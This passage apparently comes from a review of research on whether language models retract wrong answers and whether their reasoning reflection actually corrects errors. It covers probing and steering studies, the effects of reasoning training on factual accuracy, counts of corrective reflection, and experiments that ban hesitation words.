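A model might fail to retract a wrong answer because its internal state doesn't mark the answer as wrong, or because the state does but the model doesn't write that the answer is wrong. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 answers to trivia, web-search and science questions, half of them correct and half wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo. They then applied the probes to each model's internal state just after an answer in WIKIDATA or CELEBRITY. The probe's score, which they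 call the model's momentary belief, measures how closely that state resembles the state after a true answer.

The score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Low scores tended to precede retractions. Uncertainty predicted retraction far less well. Yang and Jia tested three measures of uncertainty, including how often the model gave the same answer in five attempts. They scored each by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen retracted answer above a randomly chosen unretracted one. All three scored between 0.505 and 0.533, where 0.5 is chance.

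Yang and Jia conclude that the models let errors stand because they internally take them to be true. But the probes may have done poorly on the models' own errors because they were trained on errors written by a different model. Ye and colleagues' probe also did much worse on models' own first mistakes than on errors in general. When Yang and Jia trained a separate probe on right WIKIDATA answers and Llama's own wrong ones, it classified them with 81.9% accuracy. So Llama's internal state seems to contain some sign of its own errors, though not one that leads it to retract them. Even this is uncertain, because some of the right answers came from a database rather than from Llama, and the probe may partly have learned to detect answers that Llama wouldn't have given.

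### Steering a model towards retraction

Prediction doesn't establish cause, so Yang and Jia also steered the models. From the probes' training questions, they calculated a direction:

v = average state after right answers − average state after wrong answers

They then added or subtracted a multiple of v at the last token of an answer, without intervening on later tokens. Subtracting v made all three models retract more than 70% of answers, and adding it brought retraction close to zero. Because v came from unrelated questions, this is strong evidence that it controls retraction across different kinds of factual answer.

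It does not make the retractions more accurate. Half of Llama's test answers were right and half wrong, so the published rates can be converted into counts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIKIDATA, unchanged | 155 of 601 | 17 of 601 | 90.1% |
| WIKIDATA, v subtracted | 557 of 601 | 523 of 601 | 51.6% |
| WIKIDATA, steered by a second probe | 446 of 601 | 108 of 601 | 80.5% |
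| WIKIDATA, fine-tuned | 508 of 601 | 142 of 601 | 78.2% |
| CELEBRITY, unchanged | 61 of 413 | 18 of 413 | 77.2% |
| CELEBRITY, v subtracted | 317 of 413 | 343 of 413 | 48.0% |
| CELEBRITY, fine-tuned | 373 of 413 | 42 of 413 | 89.9% |

On CELEBRITY, the steered model retracted more right answers than wrong ones, so using steering as a remedy requires a separate way to decide which answers to retract. Yang and Jia used the probe trained on Llama's own answers, subtracting v when the probe classified an answer as wrong and adding v when it classified the answer as right. The results came close to those of fine-tuning without changing the model's weights.

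Steering works partly by making the model keep writing after its answer. With v subtracted, Llama stopped straight after its WIKIDATA answer in 0.2% of cases instead of 74%. But when Yang and Jia added "is" to every answer, which removes this difference, steering still raised recall from 57% to 97%. They traced the remaining effect by copying single components from the steered model into the unsteered one. Attention lets each new word draw on earlier ones. Attention weights set how much each earlier word counts, and value vectors carry its content. Copying the attention weights raised recall only to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%. Steering therefore seems to change mainly the content that later words receive from the answer, and much less how strongly they attend to it.

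### Fine-tuning on verdicts

Yang and Jia also trained the models to retract. They took answers like those in the test and added "is the correct answer" to right ones and "is not the correct answer" to wrong ones. The fine-tuned model learned to label each answer as correct or incorrect, but did not have to supply a better one.

After fine-tuning, Llama's recall on WIKIDATA rose from 0.26 to 0.85, and its precision fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The drop in precision looks mild only because half the test answers were wrong. If nine in ten answers were right, as they might be on easier questions, the fine-tuned model would retract about 85 wrong answers and 213 right ones out of 1,000. The original model would retract about 26 wrong answers and 25 right ones. On CELEBRITY, however, both recall and precision improved.

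Training seems to have changed more than the models' wording. The original probes, applied to the fine-tuned models, separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. The original steering direction still worked, switching the verdict between "is" and "is not" without changing the trained phrase.

All of these results are in-distribution: each fine-tuned model answered new questions of the kind it had trained on. Nobody tested a model trained on WIKIDATA on CELEBRITY. The closest thing in the appendices is a test of steering directions. Yang and Jia calculated one direction from right and wrong WIKIDATA answers and applied it to CELEBRITY, where Llama retracted 56% of its wrong answers and about 42% of its right ones. They describe this as poor generalisation because the direction from the unrelated questions produced more retractions. It was, however, the more discriminating of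 the two on CELEBRITY, since the other took back 77% of wrong answers and 83% of right ones. Either way, the test involved no training in retraction. (Other researchers have trained models on admissions of factual error and tested them on other kinds of misconduct, a bigger jump than the one missing here.)

### From factual questions to word problems

Yang and Jia tried v, the direction from their factual questions, on one task outside factual recall. They collected 188 GSM8K solutions in which Llama 3.1 8B reached a wrong answer, and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token in each. They then subtracted v at that token and the nine before it.

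In one problem, a 200 GB download fails 40% of the way through and has to start again from the beginning. Llama had written that 60% of the file remained. With steering, it then wrote that the download had to restart and counted the whole 200 GB.

Llama reached the right answer in 37.8% of the 188 cases with v subtracted and in 17.6% with v added. It was right in none without steering, because Yang and Jia had selected only failures. Adding v should discourage correction, so the 17.6% suggests that almost any disturbance will fix some failed solutions. The difference of about 20 points is a better estimate of the direction's own effect, and it matches the 20% that Yang and Jia report in their main text. Steering began nine tokens before the mistake, so in some cases it may have prevented the mistake rather than helped Llama correct it.

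Surprisingly, a direction found in answers to trivia questions also affects arithmetic reasoning, which suggests that the two kinds of correction share some mechanism. A general error monitor would need something like this. But GPT-4.1 had already found the errors, and knowing the location had also helped in Tyen and colleagues' experiment. Yang and Jia don't report how the same steering affects correct solutions. Their experiment also involved no training in mathematics, so it can't show that such training improves the correction of facts.

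### Factual accuracy before and after reasoning training

By spring 2025, developers had reported opposite effects of reasoning training on factual accuracy. DeepSeek reported that R1 did better than its predecessor on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, but OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation by comparing released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. They tested the models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a collection of easier trivia questions. The results seemed to depend on how the developers had trained the models.

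| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
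| Imitation only | Llama 3.3 70B → its R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Imitation only | Llama 3.1 8B → its R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Tsui found that DeepSeek's distilled models were far better than ordinary ones at correcting planted errors. The 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model improved sharply on object tracking but lost five points on SimpleQA, so strong correction on puzzles evidently does not guarantee better factual answers.

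Yao and colleagues' three-way pattern is less well supported. They trained none of the models themselves, and the models that had both kinds of training came from large developers, whose other training may account for the gains. DeepSeek, for example, also trained R1 on material outside mathematics and code. Some of the largest drops in accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge. MiMo's 30-point fall on TriviaQA is too large to explain easily by forgetting, and Yao and colleagues found that models with only one kind of training often got stuck repeating themselves or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. They report only accuracy, so a model that never finishes counts the same as one that gives a made-up answer. Huan and colleagues' model, which was also trained by reinforcement learning without imitation first, improved in every subject they tested.

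They also report that one-route training erases internal signs of uncertainty, citing a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. This evidence is doubtful because nearly all the probe's accuracy scores match the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA to the decimal place, as they would if the probe labelled every answer correct. MiMo got 15.5% of its answers right, so a probe that labelled every one of them wrong would have scored 84.5%.

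Another comparison from the same month, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), included DeepSeek-V3 and R1 and found much more hallucination after reasoning training on all three of its benchmarks. One of these was TruthfulQA, in which a trained judge decides whether the model's answer is truthful. The two results need not conflict, because R1 can recall more facts than V3 and still give more untruthful answers on a different test. The paper suggests that the reward causes the increase, because it depends only on the final answer and does not penalise false statements along the way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the effect of full reasoning training on hallucination as debated.

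Some evidence suggests that training on mathematics leaves reasoning about facts underdeveloped. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling four reasoning models to think step by step gave small but consistent gains on factual questions, such as 1.1 points on TriviaQA for gpt-oss-20b. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, and three of the models got worse. Without the instruction, the models apparently reasoned as well as they could about mathematics but not about facts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on factual questions then improved their recall, so training in the subject itself can reduce this weakness.

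### Switching reasoning on

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off holds its knowledge fixed, but it can't show the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both cases. These are Zhao, Hooi and Ng's results on 800 SimpleQA questions, with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and with it on at a low or default setting.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
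|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |

These models are from 2025, and some had different instructions about when to decline, so the rows are not a ranking. Within its row, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer wrong answers but no more right ones, so its whole improvement came from declining to answer. Declining helps the reader but does not repair the error. Gemini answered more often and was wrong more often.

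Where reasoning does raise accuracy, little of the gain may come from checking. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA was 20.6% with no reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. The filler therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain, although it contained no candidate answer and no checking. The extra words seem to help by giving the model more computation before it answers.

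Real reasoning helps by bringing up related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed any statement that disclosed the answer and gave Gemini the rest of the list with reasoning off, and it still answered correctly. This may be why Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that models encode but can't recall directly. In all these cases the model gets better at answering, which can happen without it getting better at retracting wrong answers.

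### False facts inside a chain of reasoning

The same process can also lead the model to wrong answers, because the facts it brings up may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check each fact in Gemini's reasoning. On SimpleQA, reasoning chains containing only true facts ended in a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On a second, simpler set of questions, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which exaggerates the gap, but a smaller difference remained between chains for the same question. The study's labels don't distinguish false facts the model later rejected from those it kept. Still, the gap should be small if models reliably caught such errors as they reasoned.

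Asked what a character says in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, a model trained only by reinforcement learning invented a line and repeated variations of it until it reached its length limit. Yao and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of that model's wrong SimpleQA answers, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training.

In other cases the reasoning builds support for the error. Zhao, Hooi and Ng describe gpt-oss-20b trying to recall when an AI research association had honoured someone. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, citing a list on the association's website that it had no means of consulting. The year was wrong. This is confirmatory reflection, and in a factual question nothing on the page interrupts it. (Zhao, Hooi and Ng add that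 wrong answers first appear earlier in longer chains, after 17% of the text instead of 46%. But they measure position as a share of the whole, and the longer chains were more than eight times as long, so in absolute terms the wrong answers probably came later.)

Across 14 models, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy, and it often increased the number of wrong answers. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, the share of wrong SimpleQA answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort, so longer reasoning mostly led it to guess more often rather than abandon correct answers.

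In Tsui's benchmark, adding "Wait" led models to correct most of the planted arithmetic errors they had left uncorrected. Zhao, Hooi and Ng used the same word to lengthen the reasoning of the DeepSeek distillations and the Qwen3 models, adding it whenever a model was about to stop, but accuracy on factual questions only fluctuated. One distilled model with 14 billion parameters cut its wrong answers on SimpleQA by more than 12 points, but in about 89% of the cases where it dropped a wrong answer, it declined to answer instead of giving the right one.

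Longer reasoning helped much more when the model could consult a source. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on questions about obscure facts from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and increased its wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

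## Counting how often reflection changes the answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer partway through its reasoning, then recalculates, tries a second method or writes "let me double-check" before giving a final answer. If this extra text corrects errors, the final answer should be right more often than the first one. Several research groups have checked this in large numbers of reasoning traces. The errors in these traces are mostly the models' own, so this approach avoids the main weakness of tests with planted errors.

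### Finding the first answer in a long trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read each problem together with a model's reasoning and list every line that gave an answer. They call these candidate answers. The extractor only had to identify what the question asked for and carry out any trivial last step, without solving the problem or judging the answer. For example, if a problem asks for the remainder of N after division by 1000, and a line gives N as 123456, the extractor records 456. People who checked 426 of the extracted answers accepted about 94% of them.

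A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. Kang and colleagues treat the text between two successive candidates as one reflection, which can have five outcomes.

| Answer before | Answer after | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

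They applied this method to eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, Olympiad Bench, AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. More than half of the solutions were to AIME problems, because the researchers sampled 32 solutions to each one.

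Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The averages in the paper's token table give a slightly lower range of 15% to 41%. Models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per solution on MATH-500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024.

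### Training on more reflection

Models learn more from traces that contain a lot of reflection, which is odd if reflection rarely corrects anything. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at its first through sixth candidate answers and had the original model write a final reply from each cut. This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, and the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set.

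Models trained on the longest version of Qwen3-8B's traces scored an average of 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per solution. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, reflection accounted for 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time.

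These traces could hardly have taught correction, since Kang and colleagues had chosen them for repeating the right answer. They therefore ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace that included a correction and a trace in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets in which the share of corrective traces ranged from 0% to 100%, and measured how often the trained models followed a wrong candidate with a right one. For Llama, the rate was 5.3% after training only on corrective traces and 5.0% after training on none. For Qwen, it was 3.6% and 4.1%. Mixing the two kinds of trace did little better, and final accuracy barely changed.

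This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because it counts only reflections that began from a wrong answer. It also agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that imitating recorded corrections does little to help a model correct its own errors. Tsui, however, had fine-tuned the same Llama model on correction traces and greatly improved its recovery from planted errors. These results are compatible because Tsui compared the trained model with the untrained one, while all of Kang and colleagues' models had trained on some kind of reflection. Kang and colleagues also tested their models on mathematics, the subject they had trained on, and if the training doesn't improve correction there, it produces no improvement that could transfer to other subjects.

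Reinforcement learning also raised first-answer accuracy much more than it raised the gain from reflection. Kang and colleagues compared two released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1. In the larger one, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3.

### "Wait" before and after the jump

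A model may settle on an answer before or after it first writes one down. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) therefore cut reasoning traces at successive points, asked the model for its answer at each point, and recorded the probability it gave to the right answer. In traces that reached the right answer, this probability usually jumped instead of rising steadily. The researchers call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall".

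They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's distilled R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on only about 1,000. In traces that ended correctly, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump, but R1-32B's "waits" were about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80% in the answer's probability. After the jump, the two models used the word about equally often. Training on a thousand examples apparently taught s1.1-32B to write "wait" but not when it is useful.

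The categories describe only where the word appears, so a "wait" that achieved nothing still counts as a rethink if it comes before the jump. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. They also found that, at the start of a paragraph, R1-32B gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. This is some evidence that the model doesn't hesitate purely out of habit, though harder problems could produce both more errors and more hesitation.

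Counts of reflection words are a weak guide to accuracy. In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also takes images as input, to describe a physical system before calculating anything. The share of responses containing expressions such as "wait", "rethink" or "verify" fell from 61.8% to 1.0%. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on two physics benchmarks and rose by 2.5 on a third. The researchers suggest that the trained model had less to fix because it set problems up correctly, but they did not count how often it corrected itself.

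### Changes of approach in crosswords and puzzles

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the largest count in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models by reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces at different stages of training. Besides mathematics, the tasks were cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocks aside to free a car. They used GPT-4o to look for shifts, places where a model abandons one approach for another, whether or not it has already given an answer.

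Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces and did not become more helpful as training went on. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a shift reached the right answer 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the rest. The results for each task are more informative than this comparison, which is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, a task the model almost never solved.

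| Task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, part of the gap arises because models change approach more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The apparent advantage in crosswords was not statistically significant after the same adjustment. Even on a single problem, a model may change approach because its attempt is already failing, so the remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that changing approach does harm.

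They also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but reported its shift rate as 0.00% to 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table. In that table, R1 was right in only 54.3% of the traces without a shift. Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% accuracy for the updated R1 on the same benchmark, so the test conditions or the scoring probably lowered R1's score here. The study is therefore much better evidence about small models than about strong ones.

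### Repairs as a share of wrong answers

A low share of corrective reflections can mean that a model corrects badly or that it has little to correct. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 92.2% of the time, so 100 solutions contain about 8 wrong first answers and nearly 600 reflections. If the model had corrected every wrong first answer once, corrective reflections would have made up about 1.3% of the total.

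Correction should be measured as the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs. Kang and colleagues report first and final accuracy for each benchmark. The difference between the two is the correction gain, which reflects repairs minus correct answers that became wrong.

| Benchmark | First answer wrong, Qwen3-8B | Net repairs, Qwen3-8B | Net repairs ÷ wrong first answers, Qwen3-8B | Same ratio, range across eight models |
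|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.8% | 5.2 points | 67% | 29% to 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 27.3% | 7.6 points | 28% | 12% to 28% |
| AMC | 8.4% | 1.2 points | 14% | −29% to 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.1% | 2.9 points | 9% | 2% to 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 0.4 points | 2% | −3% to 9% |

A negative ratio means that reflection changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On this measure, Qwen3-8B fixed two thirds of its few errors on the easiest benchmark and almost none on AIME 2024.

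Some of the MATH-500 repairs may not be real corrections, because the extractor was wrong about 6% of the time and the net repairs amount to only 5.2% of solutions. Many MATH-500 answers are expressions, which a program can mark wrong because of how they are written, while AIME answers are always whole numbers. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of repair when they examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 made after answering. Only five wrong answers became right, all through changes to formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

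In another experiment, Kang and colleagues avoided having to mark the first candidate. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as an answer appeared, and compared accuracy with and without the interruption. On MATH-500, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, so further reasoning had removed 3.0 of the 5.6 points of error, or 54%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.9%, so further reasoning had removed 19% of the errors, far more than the 2% in the table. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer, which would make reflection look more useful than it is. The two estimates for AIME 2024 differ too much to treat either as exact.

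Kang and colleagues present early stopping as a way to save computation. It cut tokens by 29.9% but lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. Adding a second classifier that allowed more reflection on problems likely to need it reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token savings to 24.5%.

*REIN* (2026), which trains a model to reflect on a draft and to decline when it is unreliable, reports the counts needed for both ratios. Reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The repairs amount to 2.6% of all drafts. Depending on the denominator, the same result could be described as reflection hardly ever helping, or as reflection fixing about one wrong draft in nine while rarely spoiling a right one.

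### Errors repaired before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' counts also leave out any error that a model corrects before it gives a candidate answer. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) separates reflection during reasoning from reflection after a final answer because reflection during reasoning can change how the model reaches its answer before there is an answer to compare.

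In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), Lee, Agarwal and colleagues divided 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and debating questions into steps and recorded how the steps were connected. On average, each trace contained 19.1 checks within the reasoning and 6.1 checks of the final answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the new step was more likely to be right than the old one, and more likely to be used in reaching a correct final answer. Models checked whole solutions more often on science questions than on mathematics questions, so patterns from mathematics may not hold in other subjects. Gemini models labelled most of the traces, and their labels for how steps were connected matched those of human annotators only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

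Most of these earlier checks don't find errors either. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label the reflections of four reasoning models on mathematics problems. They separated rechecks, which verify an intermediate result, from rethinks, which change the strategy. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result, and the other 5% to 15% corrected something, several times the rate that Kang and colleagues found after a first answer. If this rate held for the 19 checks per trace in Lee and colleagues' data, an average trace would contain one to three repaired steps. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and definitions, but it shows how many corrections a count of changed answers could miss.

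Counts of visible corrections also miss errors that models bypass silently. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models silently bypassed a planted error in 45.3% of continuations and visibly corrected it in 27%. The visible correction rate also depended on the counting method, since a rule-based search had found only 18.3% before a language model checked the labels.

### When a check is worth making

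A check that confirms an answer can still be useful, because the answer was uncertain beforehand and agreement between two different methods is a good reason to trust a result. But the check has to be able to show that the answer is wrong, unlike the repeated misreading of a graph in Tian and colleagues' speed problem.

Models don't seem to reserve their checks for problems where errors are more likely. Long and colleagues found that the share of reflective steps was higher on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems for every model they tested. They argue that a model should check more where errors are likely and less where similar checks have rarely found any. Their system, which discourages rechecks that seem unnecessary based on past experience, cut tokens by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

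*Reflective Confidence* (2025) compares two ways to respond when a model's confidence drops during reasoning. When the model went back to the previous sentence and tried again, 35.4% of the interrupted solutions ended correctly, compared with 65.8% when a prompt told it to reflect on its reasoning. Some of these solutions might have ended correctly without any interruption, but the comparison suggests that reflection added something beyond another attempt.

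The content of the reflection may matter too. Chen, Wu and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace just after that answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62. They did not try the prompt on right answers or test how many of the 62 a plain second attempt would have corrected. They report that MiniMax-M2, a newer model, monitors its own reasoning more effectively, so counts from R1 and QwQ may be too low for later models.

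d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did include right answers when they prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter model to reconsider. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain. In crosswords, it rose only from 9.7% to 10.2%. Their counts show what happened to the individual answers.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
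|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50,574 of about 216,900 (23%) | 23,500 of about 103,100 (23%) |
| Cryptic crosswords | 5,380 of about 75,100 (7%) | 5,004 of about 8,100 (62%) |

The mathematics score rose because the model started with far more wrong answers than right ones. If a model started with about half its answers right, and corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as this model, it would gain nothing. In crosswords, the same prompt led the model to abandon most of its right answers, so a prompt that helps in mathematics can have almost no effect on accuracy in another subject.

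## Removing hesitation words and testing which reasoning steps matter

Researchers can count how often an answer changes after a model writes "wait", but the count doesn't show whether the answer would have changed without the word. To test this, they stop the model from writing the word, add it where the model would have finished, or alter a single reasoning step, then check whether the answer changes.

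### Banning hesitation words

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced NoWait, a method that prevents a model from writing hesitation markers. To choose the words, they had QwQ-32B attempt AIME 2025 in 32 separate runs and picked the words it used most often. Some of the 17 entries on their list are clearly hesitation markers, such as "wait", "hmm" and "double-check", but others are ordinary words, such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". For each model they tested, they collected every token in its vocabulary that contained a listed word, including variants such as "WAIT". They then removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

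Before choosing each token, a model scores every candidate, and a higher score means a higher probability. NoWait replaces the scores of the banned tokens with a large negative number, so the model almost always picks another token. It doesn't change the model's weights. The accuracies below are percentages, first without the ban and then with it. The first three models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues class the rest as distilled, meaning that they learned from a stronger model's output.

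| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | – | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | – | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 69.2 → 63.1 | 13–16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | 59.6 → 54.8 | 16–29% |
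| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | 57.1 → 51.7 | 15–38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | 53.5 → 76.3 | 23–47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | 49.1 → 40.9 | 4–40% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | 54.1 → 42.8 | 19–38% |

The three models trained by reinforcement learning lost almost no accuracy in mathematics. A two-point change on AIME is only 3 attempts out of 150. Some of the gains may also come from the scoring, which counted a solution as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without finishing. Shorter reasoning reaches that limit less often. Skipping the reasoning reduced accuracy far more, cutting Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 to 25.3%.

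The distilled models did about as well as before on the easier AMC problems but scored lower on AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned to reason by imitating text in which such words mark the turns, so the ban disrupts the structure of their reasoning. The losses of 13 to 17 points on AIME 2025 may be overstated, because the three smaller Qwen3 models all scored higher on that test than Qwen3-32B before the ban, which is hard to believe. Their losses of about 5 points on AIME 2024 look more reliable. The last two models in the table lost 8 to 11 points on both AIME tests.

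GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, gives a less favourable picture than mathematics. Even Qwen3-32B lost 6 points there, or 12 questions. Wang and colleagues call the decrease slight, but four of the other five models lost between 5 and 11 points. (The exception, Qwen3-4B, supposedly gained 23 points and overtook the unmodified 32-billion-parameter model. That is probably an error in the scoring or the table.)

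They also tested two models that reason about images. Kimi-VL's responses became 40% to 60% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.3 points on four benchmarks. QvQ-72B's responses became 21% to 30% shorter, and its accuracy fell by up to 4 points. Both models lost the most accuracy on EMMA-mini, which mixes mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding questions that need both text and pictures. On two video benchmarks, QvQ's accuracy fell by 1.9 points on one and stayed level on the other.

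It isn't clear how much of any loss comes from missing reflection, because a model that can't write "any" or "other" may simply write worse. Wang and colleagues did not try banning equally common words unrelated to reflection.

Banning hesitation words also doesn't stop models from checking their work. On an AMC problem with two equations relating positive numbers x and y, Qwen3-32B normally solved the equations and then repeatedly rechecked the same algebra. With the ban, it still discarded an impossible root and substituted x = 27 and y = 9 back into both equations, but only once.

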